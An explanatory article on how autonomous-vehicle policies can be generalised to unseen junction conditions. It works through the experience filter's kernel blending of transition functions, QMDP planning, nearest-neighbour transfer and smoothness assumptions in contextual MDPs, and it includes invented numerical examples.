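# Generalising autonomous vehicle policies to new conditions from past experience

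## What is a new condition for a self-driving vehicle, and how can past driving help?

In an autonomous vehicle, software steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road. Much of that software learns from data, either by copying human drivers or by trial and error in a simulator. Developers can collect only a limited amount of data, and road conditions vary endlessly, so every such vehicle eventually meets conditions that its training did not cover. The problem of generalisation is how to drive well in those conditions. One family of methods relates the new condition to conditions from earlier drives and builds the vehicle's behaviour from what the software learned in them.

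A condition here is the set of features of a place or moment that change how one should drive. It is unseen if the vehicle has no training data of its own for it. For example, suppose a car at a stop sign at a T-junction has to turn onto a road where the other traffic does not stop. Parked cars hide part of that road, traffic is medium, and the drivers on it are aggressive. The car has practised at junctions with each of these features, but never at one with all three. This example follows an experiment in which *Experience Filter* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2023) described each junction by its corner visibility (clear or blocked), traffic density (low, medium or high) and driver behaviour (cautious, normal or aggressive), giving 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 kinds of junction.

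### The junction as a decision problem

A policy is a rule that gives the vehicle's action for each situation. Yildiz and colleagues allow three actions at the junction: stop, edge forward, or go. The state is the part of the situation that matters for the choice. In their model, it consists of where the car is relative to the stop sign, whether it has a clear line of sight, where the other vehicle is, whether that vehicle blocks the way, and how aggressive its driver is, giving 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 192 possible states. The reward assigns a number to each outcome, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for waiting. The transition function, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the car takes action a in state s. It contains everything about how other drivers respond, such as whether they slow down when the car edges forward.

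The states, actions, rewards and transition function make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the steps ahead, usually with later rewards counted less than earlier ones.

A real car cannot observe the full state, because parked cars hide traffic and no sensor measures another driver's aggressiveness. It receives only noisy, partial observations. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds these observations to the model, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The car then maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation. Edging forward can therefore be better than either stopping or going, because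 it improves the view, even though it takes time.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the transition function. Let a completed turn be worth +1 and a collision −100. Where drivers are cautious and going ends in a collision once in 500 attempts, the expected reward of going is 0.998 − 0.2, or about 0.8. Where drivers are aggressive and the rate is 3 in 100, it is 0.97 − 3, or about −2. If waiting is worth roughly zero, the right action flips, although the car, its sensors and its preferences have stayed the same. (These collision rates are absurdly high for real traffic, but lower rates with a costlier collision give the same flip.)

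### Why a policy fails away from home

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. Training fits the policy to the situations in its data, and expecting it to do equally well later assumes that later situations come from the same source. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

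The shift can affect different parts of the decision problem. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) classify these shifts using contextual MDPs, in which each condition selects one MDP from a collection. Location changes the situations in which the car starts, weather and light change what it observes, and the road surface changes the transition function. Most research on shift in driving concerns perception, according to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). That leaves out much of the problem, since a film of ice may barely alter the camera image but greatly lengthen the stopping distance.

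*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) lists road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact as the main differences between cities, and several of these can change at once. A policy that imitates the drivers of one city can fail in another. One reason is geographic overfitting, the term *Shift & Drift* (2026) uses when a policy has memorised features of the map or local traffic habits instead of learning driving principles that hold anywhere.

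A policy can also cause a shift through its own mistakes, even in a familiar place. Recordings of competent drivers mostly contain the positions those drivers get into, so they hardly cover the situation of a policy that has copied them and then rolled half a metre past the stop line. Its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors build. *DriveMLP* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on the states that its own actions lead to, so that it also practises recovering.

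### Four kinds of novelty

The example junction is an unseen combination of known features. Such combinations are normal because each added feature multiplies the number of possible combinations. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes driving environments by scene type, season, weather, time of day and the other road users or animals present. The first four alone give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, even with weather limited to dry, rain and snow.

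A condition can also be new because one feature takes a value between known values. If the car has practised with 5 and with 20 passing vehicles a minute, 12 a minute is only mildly new. Forty a minute is outside the known range, where past driving helps much less because traffic may behave differently when the gaps between vehicles are smaller.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the distinctions with friction and gravity. Suppose friction varies between 0.5 and 1 in training while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is then an unseen combination, and a test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range. The policy never trains with both factors reduced, so it has no experience of how they act together. Similarly, at the junction, a self-driving car may have met aggressive drivers only when its view was clear, and blocked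 views only when other drivers were cautious. It would then have had no practice with a fast car that appears late from behind a parked van.

Kirk and colleagues judge the easiest new conditions to be values between known ones on an ordered scale, followed by new combinations that involve unordered categories, and then values beyond the known range of an ordered scale. They consider a category absent from training, such as a type of road user the car has never encountered, to be the hardest. They see no reason to expect standard methods to work for anything beyond the known range without prior knowledge or some adaptation on the spot.

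The last kind of novelty is a feature nobody listed. Hawkins points out in *Defining the operating environment* that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. A description made of visibility, traffic and driver behaviour has no entry for the sun, so a junction gets the same description at sunset as at noon. A method that measures similarity on that description will find a perfect match and rely on it fully. This seems the most worrying of the four kinds, because the other three appear in the description as something new.

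### Before, during or after the drive

Zero-shot transfer means acting in an unseen condition without first collecting data there. Online adaptation means adjusting a model or policy during a drive, using data collected on that drive. In retraining, developers gather data from the new condition and produce a new version of the policy before sending the vehicle back.

Kirk and colleagues give two reasons to care about zero-shot transfer even where a policy can learn later. First, the policy must perform reasonably well from the start, or deploying it would be unsafe. Second, safety checks take considerable resources, and a policy that keeps changing needs repeated checks. Their definition of zero-shot transfer still allows a policy to adapt online within a single drive, as long as it had no data from the condition beforehand.

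Online adaptation can respond to things that no developer foresaw, but it has no correct answers to learn from during a drive. Fang and colleagues describe how this lets small errors compound and the parameters drift, since each update starts from the previous one. Their safeguard keeps an update only if the updated model would have predicted the car's recent movement better than the old model did. They acknowledge that this check is a stand-in for good planning and does not directly test whether the car avoids collisions.

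Developers now routinely retrain driving policies for new cities, which Wang and colleagues call slow and expensive, mainly because it requires recordings of human drivers in each city. They propose building a simulator from the new city's map, speed limits and traffic density, and having copies of an existing policy train against one another in it before the vehicle arrives.

### Ways of using past driving

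One way to use past driving is to blend stored policies or models. Developers train one for each of several conditions, and for an unseen condition the software blends them, giving the most weight to those from similar conditions. At the example junction, the policy for a blocked view, medium traffic and normal drivers would get a large weight, and the one for a clear view, light traffic and cautious drivers would get almost none. The experience filter of Yildiz and colleagues works this way. It needs no data from the new junction except the junction's features, but it assumes that parameters halfway between those of two policies produce sensible driving in a condition halfway between the two they were trained for.

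Another approach is to infer the condition while driving and recombine learned dynamics, which are models of how the vehicle moves in response to steering, throttle and brakes. The software compares the vehicle's actual response with what each model predicts and favours the models that fit, so nobody has to name the condition in advance. Abdulquddos (2022), in *Adapting to Unseen Driving Conditions Using Context-Aware Neural Networks*, adds a separate context module to a driving network for a similar purpose, and tests it by altering the torque and steering response of a simulated car. This approach depends on getting the evidence before any harm occurs. Gentle driving on ice, for example, reveals little about grip until the car has to brake.

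Retrieval uses an experience memory, which stores past situations with the action taken and the outcome. The software searches it for cases like the present one. At the junction, it might find a case where the car edged out past a parked van, an oncoming driver did not slow down, and the car stopped in time. Storing individual cases preserves detail that averaging would lose, and developers can add a case without retraining anything. But two scenes can look alike and differ in the one respect that matters, and a good outcome may have been luck.

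The rival approach is to train one policy on all the available data, without an explicit comparison. Developers often add domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random in the hope that the real ones fall within that range. The underlying hypothesis, stated in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), is that more diverse training data leads to better generalisation. Abdulquddos objects that no training set can cover an infinite range of conditions, and Yildiz and colleagues object that a policy learned from pooled data gives only average performance in each. In the invented numbers above, pooling the two junctions equally gives a collision rate of 1.6% and a value for going of about −0.6, so the pooled policy would wait even where the drivers are cautious. This averaging happens only if the policy cannot tell the junctions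 apart. A network whose inputs include evidence of the condition can act differently in each, and may in effect learn the comparison by itself.

### When the past misleads

Using past experience can make a vehicle drive worse in new conditions. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer as using knowledge from a source and getting worse learning or performance in the target as a result. The comparison is with what the vehicle would have done without that experience, which at a junction might be to wait.

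Past experience can mislead even when the new condition closely resembles the old one. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) uses the task of balancing an upright pendulum, where the source and target have identical dynamics except that the control works in the opposite direction. A policy learned on the source would therefore push the pendulum the wrong way in the target. Similarly, when a car moves from Boston to Singapore, traffic drives on the other side of the road, so at a T-junction the vehicles in the nearest lane come from the right instead of the left.

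According to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), transfer can cause problems when an algorithm relies on similarities that do not exist, and low-level knowledge, such as a model of a machine's dynamics, may be especially prone to this. For lane changing, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also warns that an experienced "teacher" policy may impose preferences that do not suit the learner's present level of safety, and proposes varying the teacher's influence accordingly.

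### Operational design domain and testing

Developers can limit where a vehicle drives itself. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), these conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, gives the example of a system whose domain is a divided four-lane motorway in dry conditions.

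According to Hawkins, the developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can hand over to a human driver or come to a stable stop, which the regulation calls a minimal risk condition. Hawkins adds that no published list of conditions is guaranteed to be complete, and that an omission can lead to unanticipated hazards.

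An unseen condition can lie well inside the domain. "Urban streets, daylight, dry" includes the example junction, although the car has no data from it. The domain excludes snow and unmapped towns, but the car must still handle thousands of unfamiliar combinations within it.

Much of the testing happens in simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program that lets researchers set the driving conditions and even the vehicle's mass and engine torque. An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording, which does not change in response to the plan. A closed-loop test can show an early error growing into a crash, because the vehicle's actions change what happens next. *DriveMLP* uses a non-reactive simulator, which is only partly closed-loop because the car moves under its own control but other traffic does not respond to it. This matters at a T-junction, where most of the difficulty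 comes from how other traffic responds. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls for closed-loop failure statistics alongside open-loop accuracy.

Regulators also want evidence from outside simulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that rules a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object to the draft regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

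## How can a policy for an unseen junction be computed from junctions already driven?

With the experience filter of Yildiz and colleagues, the software learns how traffic responds to the car at each junction already driven. To compute a policy for the example junction, with its blocked view, medium traffic and aggressive drivers, it averages these responses, giving more weight to junctions that more closely resemble the new one. It then works out the best actions for a junction where traffic responds in that average way.

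### One small model for each other vehicle

The POMDP of Yildiz and colleagues has 192 states and three actions (stop, edge forward, go), and represents only one other vehicle. Each additional vehicle would multiply the number of states by 24, because its position, whether it blocks the way and how aggressive its driver is can combine in 4 × 2 × 3 ways. The model would have 4,608 states with two other vehicles and more than 110,000 with three.

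Yildiz and colleagues avoid this growth with MODIA, a framework that Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017) introduced in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*. Developers define a small decision problem in advance, and the car starts a copy of it for each vehicle it meets. Each copy recommends an action, and a rule ranks the actions and picks the highest-ranked recommendation. If stop ranks first, the car stops if even one copy recommends it. Wray and colleagues tested MODIA in six simulated scenarios and on a prototype vehicle.

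Splitting the problem into separate copies means the model cannot represent an oncoming driver who brakes because of the car in front. The rule also makes the car stop more often as traffic grows. If each of ten copies independently recommended stopping 10% of the time, at least one would do so about 65% of the time.

### Learning how traffic responds

In this model, all junctions have the same states, actions and rewards, and only the transition function differs. Storing a junction's transition function is therefore enough, because a solver can compute the policy from it whenever needed. The filter blends the parameters of these transition functions. Each function has one probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 192 × 3 × 192 = 110,592 parameters.

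If the car could observe the state, the software could estimate the transition probabilities simply by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. But the car has only a belief about the state, so Yildiz and colleagues take the most likely state at each moment and count the transitions between those. This discards the car's uncertainty, so a moment at which the belief was 55% "aggressive driver" and 45% "normal driver" counts as a full observation of an aggressive driver. The counts also depend on the transition function the software was using when it recorded the drive, because updating a belief requires one.

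The counts define a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. This is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, and it gives both a best estimate and how firmly the data support it. As a simplified example, suppose the other driver either yields or carries on when the car edges forward, and the car has seen six drivers yield and two carry on. Starting from a prior count of one for each outcome, the totals are seven and three, so the estimated probability that a driver will carry on is 3/10, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Totals of 70 and 30 would give the same estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

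The real table is much harder to fill than this because it has 576 state-action pairs, each with 192 possible next states, and a short drive will visit only some of the pairs. The estimate for the rest is the prior the developers chose.

### From features to weights

To compare junctions, the software represents each one as a list of numbers called a condition vector. Let visibility be 0 for a blocked view and 1 for a clear one. Let traffic density run from 0 (low) to 2 (high), and driver behaviour from 0 (cautious) to 2 (aggressive). The new junction is then (0, 1, 2).

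The experience kernel turns the distance between two condition vectors into a weight. Yildiz and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance, and normalise it so that the weights add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ℓ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 2ℓ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the new junction to visited junction i, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the weight falls. The blended transition function is the weighted average:

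T_new(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the car has visited three junctions. This example uses invented numbers and looks at one entry of the table, the probability that an approaching driver does not yield when the car edges forward.

| Visited junction | Vector | Squared distance | Probability of not yielding | Weight at ℓ = 1 | Weight at ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view, medium traffic, normal drivers | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
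| Blocked view, high traffic, aggressive drivers | (0, 2, 2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Clear view, low traffic, cautious drivers | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

With a length scale of 1, the blend is 0.48 × 0.30 + 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 0.39. With a length scale of 3, the third junction gets much more weight and the blend falls to about 0.32.

This small difference can change what the car does. Suppose edging forward is worth +2 if the other driver yields and −4 if not, and waiting is worth 0. Edging forward is then better than waiting only if the probability of not yielding is below one third. The car should therefore wait at 0.39 and edge forward at 0.32, even though the junction is the same and only a software setting has changed.

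At extreme length scales, the filter approximates simpler methods. As the length scale shrinks towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest junction, and the filter becomes nearest-neighbour choice, which copies the policy of the most similar junction. As it grows, the weights even out and the blend approaches the plain average of all three, 0.30. In this example two junctions tie for closest, so nearest-neighbour choice has to pick between edging forward, as at the first junction, and waiting, as at the second.

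The numbers used to code each condition matter as much as the length scale. Coding the three kinds of driver as 0, 1 and 2 implies that the step from normal to aggressive matters exactly as much as the step from medium to high traffic, or from a blocked view to a clear one, but nobody measured whether it does. If the developers had coded driver behaviour as 0, 0.5 and 1, the blend at a length scale of 1 would be about 0.34. With 0, 2 and 4 it would be about 0.46, because the junction with normal drivers would then count as far away. A developer who prefers one coding to another is making a claim about traffic and should have evidence for it.

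### Counts or probabilities

Yildiz and colleagues do not say whether the filter averages the probabilities or the counts used to estimate them. The choice makes no difference if every junction has the same amount of data, but in practice a car will have passed some junctions thousands of times and others twice.

Suppose the two similar junctions in the table have 20 observations each and the easy one, with its clear view and cautious drivers, has 2,000. Averaging probabilities still gives 0.39. Averaging counts means multiplying each junction's counts by its weight, adding them up, and then dividing. This gives about 0.16, because the easy junction has a weight of only 0.04 but a hundred times as much data as either of the others. With the payoffs above, the car would confidently edge forward at a junction full of aggressive drivers, based on evidence that comes mostly from cautious ones.

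Averaging probabilities has the opposite fault, because it gives an estimate based on two observations the same weight as one based on two thousand. Where a junction has no observations for some state and action, its prior still gets full weight. If that prior spreads probability evenly over the 192 next states, the average gives some probability to outcomes that no car has encountered, such as a distant vehicle suddenly blocking the way.

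A sensible compromise would let additional data increase a junction's weight only up to a limit, so that a well-known junction counts for more than a barely known one but never overwhelms a closer match to the new junction. Developers should state which version they use, because two teams could otherwise follow the same description and build cars that behave differently.

### From the blended model to an action

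With a transition function for the new junction, the software still has to find the best actions. Solving a POMDP exactly is expensive, so Yildiz and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP. It begins by solving the easier problem in which the car can see the full state. Let V(s′) be the best expected total reward from state s′ in that easier problem, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. The value of taking action a in state s is then

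Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′.

The car does not know s, so it averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average.

Solving the blended model is fast enough that a car could do it while approaching the junction. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the computation in each round as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For this junction that product is 110,592, which is the number of entries in the transition table, and each round uses every entry once.

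QMDP is fast because it assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step, which is false at a blind corner. This assumption inflates its value estimates, which *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows are never lower than the true values. It also leaves the planner with no reason to gather information. In their slides on *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto state that the method cannot produce policies that act to gain information, though they add that it can work surprisingly well. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that solvers of this kind are suboptimal whenever the benefit of an action that serves only to gather information outweighs the loss from taking it.

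Suppose there is an even chance that something is coming when the car is behind the parked van, which makes it too dangerous to go. Stopping has a penalty of 0.01 and edging forward has a penalty of 0.05, and the only benefit of edging is a better view. QMDP values both actions as if the car will know the state of the road a moment later, so the better view adds no value and stopping scores higher. But a moment later the van is still there and the car's belief has not changed, so the calculation gives the same result and the car could wait indefinitely.

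The model of Yildiz and colleagues partly solves this problem because its state includes whether the car has a clear line of sight. If the transition function makes going more dangerous when the view is blocked, edging forward has some value even for a planner that assigns no value to information. Edging forward may also bring the car closer to completing the turn. But how much the car edges then depends on how developers set the rewards and on what the data happen to contain, and only indirectly on how much the car would learn by looking.

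### Why blend models and not actions

A simpler scheme would skip the solver and average the stored policies' actions. If one policy would stop and another would cross at 6 metres per second, the average is to cross at 3, which keeps the car in the path of traffic twice as long as crossing at 6. Averaging the action probabilities is hardly better. A policy that goes with probability one half at each step has a 94% chance of going within four steps, whether or not the road is clear.

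Averaging transition functions avoids this problem. A weighted average of probability distributions still sums to 1, so it always describes a possible junction. The solver then finds a policy for that junction as a whole, so each action fits the ones that follow it. The best action can also change abruptly while the model changes smoothly. In the worked example, the car should switch from edging to waiting when the probability of not yielding passes one third. If the blended probability is correct, the solver makes that switch at the right point, whereas averaging the two actions would turn it into a gradual change.

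In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) study conditions that demand opposite actions. Their basic case is a control that works backwards in some conditions, as in the pendulum example. They argue that there may be no valid compromise between the control laws for the two cases. Their method infers from recent movement which case applies and alters the policy network's weights accordingly. On held-out tasks from their own benchmark, it scored 58.1% better on average than domain randomisation. The tasks involve simulated robots and simple control problems, and none involves traffic.

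Averaging the models would not work in that case either. If steering right turns the car right in one model and left in the other, an equal blend makes the car equally likely to turn either way, so the solver calculates no benefit from steering.

A milder version of this could easily occur at a junction. Suppose drivers at one visited junction always yield to a car that edges forward, and drivers at another never do. An equal blend gives a probability of one half at every attempt, so a planner using it would calculate an 87.5% chance of success within three attempts. If the new junction is equally likely to match either of the two, the true chance is 50%, and it falls to zero after the first refusal. The blend treats each driver's response as independent, but the car is actually uncertain about which kind of junction it has reached. Keeping the two models separate and updating the probability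 of each as drivers respond would handle this correctly, although the car would need to do some learning at the junction.

Some recent methods average the outputs of policies trained for that purpose. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the policy for a new goal is a weighted sum of base policies, and a network computes the weights from the current state and a description of the goal. Because the weights depend on the state, the mixture can favour one base policy while the car waits and another once it has started to turn. Averaging independently trained policies with fixed weights does not allow this shift.

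### Predicting the policy from a description

Researchers were computing policies for unseen tasks from a description of the task well before the experience filter. Most of them predicted the policy's parameters. *Learning Parameterized Skills* (da Silva, Konidaris and Barto, 2012) used this approach for a simulated robot arm that throws darts. Each task was described by the target's position, and the policy for the throw had 37 parameters. After the arm had learned to hit a sample of targets, a regression predicted the parameters for a target the arm had never aimed at.

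The predictions were useful but rough. With 10 example targets, the dart landed 70 centimetres from the new target on average, and with 24 it landed 30 centimetres away. The targets could be anywhere along 10 metres of wall and ceiling. Starting from a prediction based on 20 or more examples also reduced the practice the arm needed to reach the required accuracy, from about 22 rounds when learning from scratch to about two.

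More important for driving, da Silva and colleagues found that the 37 numbers changed smoothly as the target moved along the wall, but jumped when it passed directly above the arm. Throws to the left and to the right were different movements, and a single regression across both would have produced a movement in between. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to decide which kind of throw a target needed, and a separate regression for each kind. A junction may well have the same structure, with turning ahead of the oncoming car and turning behind it as the two movements. Blending transition functions instead leaves the solver to choose between them.

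Isele, Rostami and Eaton (2017) replaced the fixed distance with a learned one in *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance*. They assume that each policy is a combination of a few shared building blocks, and that the task's description combines a second set of blocks using the same coefficients. For an unseen task, the software finds the coefficients that reproduce the description and applies them to the policy blocks. The software learns in training how the features matter, so the result depends less on whether someone coded aggressive drivers as 1 or as 4. Learning how descriptions relate to policies requires more than three past junctions.

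Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) went further in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* by generating complete policies with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Their hypernetwork takes a task's physical parameters and the desired speed as input. In simulations of a running cheetah, a walker and a finger that spins an object, the generated policies often came close to full performance on settings held out from training. However, producing the source data took a lot of computation, because the researchers trained a separate policy for a million steps on each training task. They used 85% of the tasks for training and 15% for testing, so most test settings probably had close neighbours among the training ones.

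These methods can represent much more complicated relationships than a kernel with one length scale. But the filter can produce an answer from two or three junctions, and an engineer can see which of them the answer came from.

### Copying the nearest junction

Nearest-neighbour choice is the natural alternative to blending because it needs the same data and condition vectors. Its usefulness depends on how well a policy works unchanged at another junction. Isele and Cosgun (2017) measured this in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*. They trained networks to decide when to go in five simulated junction tasks: turning right, turning left, going straight on, turning left across more lanes, and a harder multi-lane case. They then ran each network unchanged on the other four tasks.

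Success rates were consistently low, and no copied network beat the one trained for the task. Networks trained on single-lane tasks did best on other single-lane tasks, while the network for the multi-lane left turn was substantially better on the hard case than any single-lane network. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *Driving Tasks Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicles* that policies transferred between related manoeuvres at a junction without traffic lights. The choice of source therefore matters a great deal. However, Isele and Cosgun assumed that every vehicle was always visible, so their results don't show how well policies transfer between clear and blocked views.

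A little data from the new junction helps considerably. Isele and Cosgun found that a copied network, trained further on the new task, nearly always started better than one trained from scratch. They also trained a network in simulation and then on about a minute of recorded traffic from a T-junction in Mountain View, California. It chose correctly in about 80% of trials on a separate recording from the same junction. The test was open-loop, so it covered judging gaps but not negotiating with other drivers.

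Measuring distance between descriptions is only one way to choose a source. Isele, Rostami and Eaton describe earlier work in which Sinapov and colleagues used the descriptions of two tasks to predict how well a policy would transfer between them. Training that predictor required simulating every pair of tasks repeatedly, which Isele and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) describes an agent that keeps a library of policies and chooses among them using signals it receives while acting. The agent therefore needs some experience in the new condition, which the filter does not.

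### What the experiments found

Yildiz and colleagues tested their methods on an actual autonomous vehicle and in the CARLA simulator. The vehicle trial exposed the approach to real sensors and real delays, but it did not test whether the filter drives better than competing methods across different unseen junctions. The researchers made that comparison in the simulator, where they could set the visibility, the traffic and the aggressiveness of drivers. Arranging for aggressive drivers on a real road would be impractical and unwise.

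The CARLA study covered all 18 kinds of junction, with 101 runs for each. It compared the filter with three baselines. The first copied the policy of the nearest visited junction, the second learned a single policy from all the past data, and the third learned from the test junction's own data. The third was meant to show the best result that a policy borrowed from other junctions could achieve. Yildiz and colleagues repeated the comparison at five levels of training effort, labelled 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, with higher numbers meaning more past driving.

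They conclude that the filter is a quick, low-effort and nearly optimal way to produce policies for unseen conditions, and that it outperforms the policy learned from all the data. Other work makes the second conclusion plausible. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on several grid mazes with doors in different places, without telling it which maze it was in. The agent learned an averaged policy that was suboptimal in every maze, including those used for training. Adding a network that infers the layout from a short stretch of movement largely fixed this, and in their wider tests returns were up to twice those of the baselines.

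The filter's advantage over pooled data doesn't show that blending itself helps, because nearest-neighbour choice also leaves out irrelevant junctions. Comparing the filter with nearest-neighbour choice is a better test of blending, its central idea, and the results are much less favourable. Nearest-neighbour choice had the lower mean collision risk at training efforts 3, 6 and 9, and the filter had the lower mean at 12 and 15. The spreads around these means overlap. On these results, I would not expect a developer to be able to tell the two methods apart from their driving.

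 The data do not rule out a real difference, but they do not establish one either.

Copying the nearest junction did better than the filter when there was little experience to borrow, which is when a method for borrowing experience is most valuable. This may be because a small collection has few junctions close to the new one, so the filter's blend has to draw on distant ones. In a larger collection, several junctions may differ from the new one by a single step (the example junction has four such neighbours), and averaging them cancels some of the error in each. If so, a shorter length scale might help when data are scarce. The weights add up to 1 even when every visited junction is distant, so the blend itself doesn't show that it lacks close matches.

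In one cell of the results table, nearest-neighbour choice outperforms the policy learned from the test junction's own data. This may be chance, but the learned policy doesn't set a strict limit on performance, so "nearly optimal" means close to another imperfect policy. The learned policy came from a finite amount of data and an approximate solver. The solver also maximised a reward that includes a penalty for waiting, so a policy with a lower reward can still keep further away from other vehicles.

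Yildiz and colleagues define "collision risk" as the inverse of the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, rather than as a crash rate. A closest approach of 2 metres scores 0.5 and one of 4 metres scores 0.25. This gives a usable number for every run, which helps when crashes are rare. But it ignores speed, even though a 2-metre gap is much more dangerous at 50 kilometres an hour than at walking pace. A car waiting properly at the line can also score badly because traffic passes close in front of it. Averaging the scores can hide close calls. One pass at 1 metre and one at 10 metres have a mean score of 0.55, the same as two passes at about 1.8 metres.

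The study's setup also favoured the filter in one respect. The condition vector contained the same three features that the researchers varied in the simulator, so it left out nothing that they had deliberately changed. Real junctions may differ in ways that the vector leaves out, as the example of the low sun showed.

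## When do similar conditions call for similar driving?

Blending junctions by similarity works only if junctions with similar descriptions also respond similarly to the car. Copying the nearest junction, like any other method that borrows from nearby conditions, depends on the same assumption. Mathematically, the dynamics must change smoothly with the condition, so that a small change in the description changes the probabilities of what happens next only slightly.

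### What smoothness means

In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), Modi, Jiang and colleagues defined this assumption for contextual MDPs. In a contextual MDP, all conditions share the same states and actions, but each condition c has its own transition function T_c and reward R_c. Their motivating example is medicine, where one patient provides too little data to learn a treatment policy and most data from other patients may be irrelevant. The software observes the condition before each episode, as a car approaching a junction would.

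A contextual MDP is smooth if, for any two conditions c and c′ and for every state and action,

Σ |T_c(s′ | s, a) − T_c′(s′ | s, a)| ≤ L_p · d(c, c′), summing over the next states s′, and

|R_c(s, a) − R_c′(s, a)| ≤ L_r · d(c, c′).

The sum in the first line is the L1 distance between two probability distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). If the probability that a driver yields falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the probability that the driver doesn't yield rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The constants L_p and L_r limit how steeply the dynamics and the rewards can change.

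Modi and colleagues assume that the constants and the distance measure are known, but for traffic they are not. Past driving can give only a lower limit on each constant. In the worked example with three visited junctions, the probabilities of not yielding at the first two are 0.30 and 0.50, and these junctions lie √2 apart, so L_p is at least 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Data from another junction could always raise that limit. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* that, without further assumptions, a finite number of evaluations gives no useful upper limit on how fast a policy's performance changes.

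### Covering the space of conditions

Modi and colleagues' algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the space of conditions into overlapping balls and treats all conditions inside a ball as one. It pools the data from each ball to estimate a single model, and marks each state-action pair as known once it has enough observations. It gives unknown states the maximum reward so that the software tries them. No developer would let a car explore live traffic this way, but the analysis shows how much experience is needed to guarantee good performance.

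The balls have to be small enough that ignoring the differences inside them does little harm. To get within about ε of the best value over H steps, the radius can be at most ε/(8HL_p), with a similar limit for rewards. With ε = 0.1, 20 steps and L_p = 0.28, the radius can be at most about 0.002, while normal and aggressive drivers are 1 apart. No ball would contain two of the 18 kinds of junction, so the algorithm could not use experience from one kind at another. For a model with 192 states and three actions, and a 5% failure probability, the guarantee also requires roughly 730 million observations of each state-action pair in each ball. These are worst-case figures, and a method can do well with far less data, but without this guarantee.

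Modi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of episodes in which the policy falls more than ε short of the best. The bound is proportional to the number of balls, apart from logarithmic factors. Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. To prove it, they place a difficult decision problem at each of many points in the space, far enough apart that smoothness lets each problem have a different answer. In each problem, one action is slightly better than the rest, and finding it at one point doesn't help find it at the others, so the software has to learn every problem separately.

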